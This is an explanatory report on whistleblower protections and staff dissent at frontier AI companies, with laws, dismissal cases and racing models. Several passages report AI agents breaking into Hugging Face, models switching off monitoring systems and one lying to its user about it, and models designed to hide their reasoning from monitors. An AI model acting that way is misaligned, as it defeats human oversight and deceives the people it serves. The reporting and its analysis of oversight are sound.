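The Future of Life Institute scored the nine companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Anthropic came first with 5.7, followed by Google DeepMind with 5.6, OpenAI with 5.4, Meta with 4.7 and xAI with 1.0.

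The order of the top three means little. The institute gave OpenAI no points for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it. Full marks for this item would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6. The scores also rely partly on companies' own survey answers, which is how Google DeepMind came second with a policy that outsiders cannot read.

None of the nine companies got any points for measuring how well its system works, for instance by counting reports, appeals and cases of retaliation. None promised to watch for retaliation for a year after an investigation ended. A company could therefore score well for its written promises even if most of its employees were afraid to use the channel.

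AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. The new version at least partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the previous one. AIWI still found no evidence that Compliance was independent of executives and the legal department. It also found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, although the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks on that point. The policy allows for notifying the board's audit committee about serious misconduct, but it does not guarantee that senior leaders will be excluded from cases that concern them.

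Reporting inside the company can be risky. AIWI's article on Anthropic cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. About 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had first reported internally, as had the whistleblowers in 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator. This is only a rough indication, because the groups differ and most of the cases had nothing to do with AI.

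One explanation for the difference is that a company can retaliate only against someone it can identify. AIWI advises employees with serious concerns to see an independent lawyer before escalating them, because the company's own lawyers must act in the company's interest.

### Outside evaluators as another route

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, much the same access as its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six employees received company computers, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking permission.

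Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of a model's internal design. METR may disclose what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR agrees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Other evaluators have weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

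Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, which gives staff a new way to raise concerns. An employee who thinks managers have misread a test can show METR the data, and METR can say so publicly, but it cannot stop a launch. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks, but those inspectors work for an agency with legal powers, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

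Employees may share most things with METR but not model architectures, which Anthropic considers likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. An employee worried about that could describe the effect to METR but not the design that causes it.

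OpenAI ran a narrower pilot, published on 22 October, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. METR reports that they found new vulnerabilities. The Wall Street Journal reports that METR also said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

OpenAI's usual terms for outside testers also restrict publication. The company told the Future of Life Institute that testers need its approval to publish what they learn from a model before its release, although they can freely publish tests of the released version. After one such evaluation, METR said OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions. But OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block any conclusions that depended on confidential information, and the public had to rely on it not to do so.

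The pilot did not give staff a general route for complaints, and talking to outsiders without clear permission is risky. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 after an investigation that examined their contacts with an outside researcher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told The Wall Street Journal that colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties, and called for clear rules on how staff can deal with auditors.

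### California's law on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use very large amounts of computing power to train a model, and some of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", which means employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Such an employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

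- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has broken the Act, for example by not following the safety framework that it had to publish.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

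SB 53 protects employees' reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, their own superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so an Anthropic employee who talks to METR has the company's permission but not the law's protection.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response to the person who made the report, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. AIWI noted that OpenAI's policy does not commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though OpenAI may provide them anyway. The policy lets any employee use the anonymous channel, which AIWI takes as a sign that OpenAI interprets "covered employee" broadly, but a court might interpret the term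 more narrowly.

If a dismissed employee sues under SB 53 and shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Abra Ganz, who works on AI risk at a non-profit, and AIWI founder Karl Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that firm enforcement would also lead companies to improve their internal channels.

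### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects a much larger group, employees in any job and any industry, and covers reports to superiors as well as to government agencies. Since 2024, courts have presumed retaliation when an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer gives a legitimate reason.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. An employee can meet this condition even if they turn out to be wrong about the law, but not by reporting only that a product is dangerous or that it breaks the company's own rules.

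### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in fields such as product safety, consumer protection and privacy. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee can report a suspected breach within the company or directly to a public authority. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an anonymous tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act.

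The directive is broader than the Californian laws in two respects. It covers conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule, even if technically lawful. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, the directive also protects people who go public if they have already made a report and nobody took appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public, or if they fear that an authority would not prevent retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Outside the EU, OpenAI's policy offers no such protection for talking to journalists and lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

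The AI Act's safety duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁵ calculations and deploy it in the EU (METR, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which sets out how to meet those duties. One of the Code's examples of a healthy attitude to risk is telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year.

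These protections mainly help people who work in Europe. An employee in San Francisco can send a tip to the AI Office but would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bill

New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of frontier models from January 2027, has no whistleblower section like the one in SB 53. Staff there have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740. It protects an employee who reports something they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger involves no violation of law.

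Illinois's general whistleblower law has covered such dangers since 2025. An Illinois AI bill, SB 315, also contains much the same protections as SB 53, including the anonymous channel and the monthly updates, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. The bill's rules on catastrophic risk would add little protection for an employee worried about a more ordinary harm.

U.S. senators and representatives from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, according to AIWI.

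Existing federal law covers some cases. The Dodd-Frank Act may protect an employee who tells the SEC that a company is misleading investors about its safety tests. But the Supreme Court has ruled that the act does not protect employees from retaliation if they reported only inside the company.

### A worked example: an age classifier for an erotic feature

Suppose a product policy employee in San Francisco tells her vice president that the company's age classifier treats 12 per cent of minors as adults. She says the company should not release an erotic feature until the rate is much lower. The company dismisses her three weeks later, before the launch, and she believes it did so because of her warning.

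| Law | Would it protect her warning? |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not |
| California's general law | Only if she reasonably believed that the plan broke a law |
| EU directive, if she worked in Dublin | Possibly, if she could connect the problem to an EU rule |
| New York or Illinois general law, if she worked there | Possibly, if the danger to minors is substantial and specific |
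| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passed it | Possibly, for the same reason |

SB 53 does not protect her, for two reasons. She is probably not a covered employee, because her job is to write rules for products. The law also does not cover this kind of harm. More than 50 of the missed minors might suffer serious harm, but in separate conversations rather than a single incident, and erotica does not involve weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control.

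Her case under California's general law depends on what she wrote. No law sets a 12 per cent limit on how many minors a classifier can miss, so a message that the classifier "isn't good enough" would probably not count as a report of a violation. Her case would be stronger if she had named a law. California's Penal Code, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly distribute harmful sexual material to a minor without taking reasonable care to find out the minor's age. She could argue that relying on this classifier is not reasonable care. Courts have not settled whether the offence covers text written by a chatbot, but she would need only a reasonable belief that the law was being broken.

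She could also report the company for deceptive advertising if it had told the public that minors could not reach the feature. The 12 per cent figure would be evidence that the claim was false, and she would not have to show that the feature had harmed anyone.

Timing also makes protection harder to claim, because the law protects information that reveals a violation, and a company that has not launched the feature can say that none has occurred. California also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, which might help her if she had refused to approve the launch. An employee's warning is most useful before a release, but her legal position may be stronger afterwards, once minors have used the feature. If the court accepted her warning as a protected report, the three-week gap would help her because it is well within the 90 days.

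In Dublin, she would need to find an EU rule that the launch would break or undermine. The AI Act bans systems that exploit children's vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. An erotic feature that some teenagers reach by mistake may not meet that definition. Privacy or consumer law might suit her better, for instance if the company had misled parents about the age check.

In New York or Illinois she could argue from the danger itself rather than the company's legal duties. The company would probably reply that erotic text is unsuitable for teenagers but not a substantial danger to public health. Her answer would be stronger if she could cite users who had come to harm after similar conversations.

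Now suppose the age check works perfectly and she objects, as OpenAI's well-being council did, that erotic chats could make adults emotionally dependent on the product. California's whistleblower laws would not cover her warning, even if the harm could be serious and affect many people, because selling adults such a product is not a crime and is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The laws also would not cover an objection that the company had not finished testing the safeguard, unless a law or the company's published safety framework required the test.

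The company's own policy might be her only remaining protection. OpenAI's policy would cover her objections in all these versions because it includes any good-faith concern that a product could harm people. But AIWI warns that internal policies usually give employees no enforceable rights, since most American technology companies keep the right to dismiss staff without giving a reason. She could therefore lose in court even if she showed that the company had broken its promise.

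Current and former employees of AI companies described this gap in a June 2024 open letter. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* quotes their complaint that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 has since filled part of the gap by covering the most extreme risks.

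A broader law would not be hard to write. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, points to a 2025 Colorado bill that would have protected reports of a substantial risk to public safety or security even when the developer had broken no law. Such a rule would let courts decide how serious a danger must be, as New York and Illinois already do. Companies can object that employees who lose ordinary arguments about a product could then claim whistleblower protection. Requiring a reasonable belief excludes some of these cases. An employee who had measured the classifier's error rate would meet that requirement more easily than one who only felt uneasy about the launch.

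## What has happened to staff who objected?

Many of the employees who have publicly objected to an AI company's handling of safety worked at OpenAI, where a series of departures began in spring 2024.

### Resignations and exit agreements in 2024

On 14 May 2024, the day after GPT-4o came out, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever announced that they were leaving OpenAI. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disasters from AI more capable than people. OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was redistributing the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

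Leike explained on X why he left OpenAI. He had disagreed with its leaders about priorities for some time, his team had struggled to get computing power, and he thought safety had lost out to new products. He wanted the company to spend "much more of our bandwidth" on preparing for the next generations of models, including on security and monitoring. No test of GPT-4o could have settled his complaint, because it was about how OpenAI divided its resources. A record of the computing power his team requested and received would have been more useful.

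In reply, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they did not yet know when they would reach their "safety bar for releases", and that it was fine if this delayed releases. Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

Other employees had left more quietly, and OpenAI's exit agreements help explain why. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which could be most of what a long-serving employee owned. When the terms became public in May 2024, Altman acknowledged the provision on cancelling equity and said OpenAI was changing it. In August he said the company had removed both the ban on criticism and its right to cancel vested equity, a right it had never used.

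The threat alone could keep people quiet, so OpenAI may never have needed to carry it out. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no complaints.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign. He told Fortune (2024) that he thought OpenAI was fairly close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and was not ready for the consequences. He suspected that many others who had resigned agreed, but said he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what staff could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

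### Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Aschenbrenner believes OpenAI really dismissed him over a different document, a memo warning that the company's security was too weak. He sent the memo to the board after a major security incident. By his account, which thezvi relays in *OpenAI #8*, human resources gave him an official warning for this and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. He says that before dismissing him, OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company, and then told him he would have been warned rather than dismissed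 if not for the security memo.

OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, the company objected to the shared document and chose a harsher penalty because he had gone to the board. In that case, a real breach of the rules and retaliation could both have played a part.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people familiar with the matter who say that other staff had also raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI told NDTV that it invests heavily in security and is one of the world's most targeted organisations. In October 2026 it disclosed that it had found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room, and federal agents charged a man who had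 been working at the company as an engineer. The case makes Aschenbrenner's worry about spies look more reasonable, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed him.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat reprinted. Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did signed anonymously. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

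1. Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding money that people have already earned.
2. Staff should have an anonymous way to report risks to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies should let staff discuss risks openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

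OpenAI had begun to meet the first request before the letter appeared. It has since set up an anonymous hotline, which partly meets the second, though reports go to the company's own Compliance team. The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and they might be wrong. It also matters most to someone who believes the company's leaders have heard a warning and ignored it. OpenAI has not accepted this request outside the European Union.

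Whether OpenAI honours the third request became the subject of a much larger dispute in 2026.

### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that relays this account from The New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter about its security.

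The two employees had identified a missing safeguard, and OpenAI later published evidence that it would have helped. On 29 October the company said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. The replay was an easier test than the real attack, because OpenAI built the monitors after learning what the attack looked like. Still, 30 hours would have given staff ample time to stop the agents.

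### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak were safety researchers, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes Wang as a programme manager on the safety team. Before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, which argued that AI companies should preserve their ability to monitor a model's chain of thought.

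In the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing efforts to build models that reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and several colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He also gave Greenblatt a copy. He told The Wall Street Journal that he had removed company secrets from it and that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

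Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt as part of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had made Korbak the technical contact for the investigation, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's internal messaging system and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI was investigating internally who had leaked the information, and security staff called in the three researchers, among others. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says that the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read what the researchers had written to him on Signal. The investigators found that some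 of the phones had disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time.

About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. A guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. Greenblatt, who now works for METR, denies giving confidential information to The Information.

By their own accounts, OpenAI gave the three different reasons:

| | What OpenAI said, by the employee's account | The employee's answer |
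|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and the company no longer trusted him | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job |
| Wang | She had repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |

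OpenAI's public explanation was more general. On the day of the dismissals, it told the news agency AFP that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts* reports. It later said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said that Wang's access to the email account was not a problem in itself, which leaves unclear what it thinks she did wrong.

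### The letter of 8 October

The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees on 8 October. They denied leaking to The Information and warned that abrupt dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. They recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and continue to allow open discussion between its researchers and outside experts, including by setting clear rules on how staff may work with outside organisations.

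OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly the next day. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces their statement, which mentions a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They would not describe the breach because they generally keep employment matters private. They also wrote, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns."

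A research leader had already told staff in a memo that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. thezvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it, since no company would announce that it opposed open discussion. Clear written rules for talking to outsiders would be better evidence, because employees could see whether managers followed them.

OpenAI's own disclosures also partly support the researchers' concern about monitoring. The company reported two cases in which its models switched off monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. In one case, GPT-6 Astra reportedly lied to the user about doing so. As with Aschenbrenner, the researchers could be right about the danger and still have broken the company's rules.

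### Retaliation or a genuine breach?

Four kinds of evidence would help an outsider tell retaliation from discipline for a genuine breach: written reasons, the timing, how the company treated other staff who behaved the same way, and an independent review.

A written reason matters because the company commits itself to it. Suppose OpenAI had written to Korbak that he sent a particular document to Greenblatt on a particular day, against a particular rule. Korbak could have disputed each point, and OpenAI could not have replaced the accusation with another later. Korbak says OpenAI gave him nothing in writing. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

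OpenAI's basic public account has not changed, as all its statements have been about sensitive information. But Korbak and Balesni say the company spoke to them about their contacts with outside safety groups, while Forlini reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to communication with METR. If the two men remember correctly, the private and public reasons differ, and American courts often treat differing reasons as a sign of pretext.

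OpenAI's silence could have innocent explanations. A detailed accusation could expose the company to a defamation claim, reveal the secrets it wants to protect or harm the reputations of the people it dismissed. OpenAI may also have learned from the Aschenbrenner case. Thezvi notes that the specific reason Aschenbrenner says he was given made the company look worse.

The timing of the dismissals fits either explanation, that the company was angry about METR's report or that it was hunting for a leaker. In late August, METR published its critical report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Korbak had helped it investigate. The article about Astra came out on 1 September. The dismissals followed both within about five weeks.

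Earlier events favour OpenAI somewhat. All three researchers had recently criticised the company or the industry in public without losing their jobs. Korbak had written on X that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he could say so. OpenAI had also begun to tighten its security before the leak. According to one of NDTV's sources, the executive in charge of that work moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August. A stricter attitude to information may therefore have had nothing to do with the researchers' opinions. But a manager who already wanted them gone could have used the leak investigation as an excuse.

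To judge whether OpenAI applied its rules evenly, an outsider would need to know how it treated employees who handled information similarly but had not criticised the company. Korbak says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. If that is right, they are weak evidence of a leak. For example, if half of innocent safety researchers use them, finding them on a suspect's phone would only double the odds that the suspect is the leaker, even if every leaker uses them.

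OpenAI questioned other people in the investigation but has not said what it found on their phones. If it found the same messages and only warned those employees, the dismissals would look like retaliation. OpenAI's account would be more convincing if the three people it dismissed had done something that nobody else did. The company says it is "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith, but gives no examples.

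An independent reviewer could compare these cases without publishing anyone's messages, but would need the investigation file, the relevant policies, and the authority to interview managers and the three former employees. No such review appears in the published accounts. Some evidence may also be gone, because messages that could have proved a leak or cleared the researchers were automatically deleted.

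OpenAI may have made an honest mistake, rather than punishing critics or responding to a real breach. Balesni himself suggested this after The Wall Street Journal published its detailed account in October, writing that part of him wished the cause was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". A frightened security team might mistake someone who was only talking to auditors for a leaker. The three would then have lost their jobs unfairly, even though nobody meant to punish them for their opinions. Their former colleagues would have nearly as much reason to be careful, since they could be mistaken for leakers too.

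### What has happened since

On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. Their 11 sets of questions covered what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They nearly asked for the missing comparison, but they would also need to know about staff who broke the same rules and kept their jobs.

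They asked for an answer by 13 November. By the start of December there was no sign of a published reply, a lawsuit by any of the three, or a formal complaint to a regulator. A complaint could exist without being public, and California employees usually have years to sue. Any of the three who sued would first have to show that the law protected their warnings, which is doubtful if the warnings were about risky model designs rather than illegal conduct.

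Congress may soon be able to press harder. According to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, the Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027 and gain the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. A congressional committee would be independent of OpenAI, but its members have their own political aims.

In November OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside assessors, which partly carried out the researchers' first recommendation. All three researchers objected to the terms. According to thezvi, they think the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to and falls short of what Altman had promised. Under the terms, Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid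 to tell the auditors what is really going on.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A company can dismiss three employees much more easily than several hundred. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research could keep up. Wang, who signed it, had coined the word "pacing" for this idea.

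Wang later said there were 1,386 signatures and guessed that the signatories were 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the companies building the most advanced models. If she is right, those companies employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people. The three dismissed researchers say nearly 400 of the signatories worked at OpenAI.

These numbers show that the worry extends far beyond a few well-known critics. The views of the other nine-tenths of staff are less clear, since they may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter. The published accounts mention no dismissals for signing, which supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent. But joining hundreds of colleagues in a general appeal is safer than working closely with outside investigators, as Balesni and Korbak did.

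The signatories wanted governments to act. Wang described the letter as a request to the US government, and The Wall Street Journal described it as a call for an international effort. A company could therefore support the idea without changing its own plans. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Altman both endorsed pacing. Others, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted to continue at full speed.

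Senator Bernie Sanders cited a petition by more than 1,100 employees, apparently the same letter, when he told Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause development. The Next Web noted at the time that the lawmakers' efforts had produced no hearing, subpoena or rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed some of their work. It is hard to credit the letter with the delays, because OpenAI's pauses followed security incidents. But the signatories may have made it easier for executives to announce delays, because executives could now expect many employees to approve.

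### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in early September 2026, days after METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. He told The Wall Street Journal that the report had been "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment" for him. In a warning that spread widely online, he said some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity.

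This was a claim about what researchers believe, and some of them have said the same in public. Balesni wrote while at OpenAI that he thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. Such statements confirm that some people who know the technology well hold this belief, but they do not measure the risk, which nobody can estimate by counting past cases.

Coxon's warning reached politicians and others outside the field, and Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing soon afterwards. The timing makes it plausible that he influenced them, but they were also responding to the break-in, METR's report and the staff letter. A critic who resigns can speak freely without a dispute over why he lost his job. But he loses any vote or veto he had inside the company, as well as access to new test results, so his knowledge soon goes out of date.

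### How the disputes ended

The table below covers the main disputes for which both the objection and the outcome are at least partly public. It cannot show how often companies listen to staff who object or how often they punish them. Disputes that staff win early rarely become public, because when a manager quietly agrees to postpone a launch, neither side has much reason to tell a journalist. The table also omits employees who quietly gave up.

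| Dispute | What happened to the decision | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google's reviewers on Bard, 2023 | Overruled, though Google limited the first release | No departure reported |
| Meta's safety staff on romantic chatbots for minors, 2024 | Overruled; Meta changed course about two years later | No dismissal reported |
| Leike on resources for safety, 2024 | Overruled, by his account | Resigned |
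| Aschenbrenner on OpenAI's security, 2024 | Unclear | Dismissed; reason disputed |
| Kokotajlo on OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Changed after the terms became public | Had already resigned |
| OpenAI's testers on the GPT-4o update, 2025 | Overruled; OpenAI withdrew the update within days | No departure reported |
| OpenAI staff on adult mode, 2025–26 | Delayed, then shelved | Ryan Beiermeister dismissed, reason disputed; another senior employee resigned |
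| Two OpenAI employees on monitoring during tests, 2026 | Overruled; OpenAI added monitoring after the break-in | No departure reported |
| OpenAI's researchers on GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Changed; OpenAI shelved the model | No departure reported |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang on monitoring and outside auditors, 2026 | OpenAI agreed in principle; they dispute that it has kept its promise | Dismissed; reason disputed |
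| Coxon on the pace of AI development, 2026 | Anthropic later delayed some training; no proven link | Resigned |

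## How does competition affect the decision to wait?

Competition shaped several of these disputes, including the one over Google's hurried launch of Bard. A company that delays a feature until its safeguard is ready may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would have preferred to wait.

### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, have built the same feature and neither has finished the safeguard. Each can wait or release now. The table shows what each company gains, in arbitrary units, with A's number first.

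| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A releases** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Releasing is better for A whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 2 by releasing and 1 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both release and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same structure to present the case for racing, which it then disputes. It notes that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their exact values.

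Now suppose a regulator takes 2 from any company that releases without the safeguard. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 2 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by waiting and 0 by releasing. Waiting is now better for each company whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 1 would have this effect, because without a penalty, releasing early is worth exactly 1 more whether the rival waits or releases. But if companies expect to escape punishment half the time, the penalty has to be more than 2. The New Mexico judgments against Meta were probably too small and too late to work as such a penalty.

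Companies can sometimes keep each other waiting without a regulator, because they release new products every few months and face the same rivals each time. Suppose each company waits as long as the other does, and after the first breach both release early for good. A company that breaches gains 1 once and loses 1 in every later round, so waiting is at least as good as releasing early if each round has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another. This works only if each company can see whether the other waited, and if no single release is valuable enough to end the race.

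Even if a disaster would hit both companies, each should wait only if it trusts its rival to wait too. Suppose any early release lowers both companies' payoffs by 5, whether one company releases or both do. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and −1 by releasing, so it should wait. If B releases, the damage occurs whatever A does, and A gets −4 by waiting and −3 by releasing, so it should release too.

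*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result with a model in which players keep racing to artificial general intelligence no matter how large the catastrophe is. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing is a mistake even for a selfish player, because it makes opponents more likely to race and because people may overestimate what the winner gains. The table's 4 for releasing alone may therefore be too high.

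### "Racing to the Precipice"

In the two-company game, a company either waits or doesn't. "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, instead lets each team choose how much safety to give up. In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), each team has a capability, *c*, and picks a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that it avoids disaster, and a disaster leaves everyone with nothing.

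Suppose two teams each gain only by winning, and each knows how capable the other is. A team with a lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level of 0.3 and still win, even if its rival gives up safety altogether. It then has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the teams are equally capable, a team that chooses any safety at all can lose to a rival that chooses none.

The paper's most surprising result is that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's progress. In a simple case, two teams' capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. If both teams know both numbers, the average lead is one-third, so the winner causes a disaster two-thirds of the time. If neither team knows either number, each does best by choosing a safety level of one-half, and the risk of disaster falls to one-half. Cutting safety a little only slightly improves a team's chance of winning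 when it doesn't know where it stands, but the same cut can decide the outcome when both teams know the race is close.

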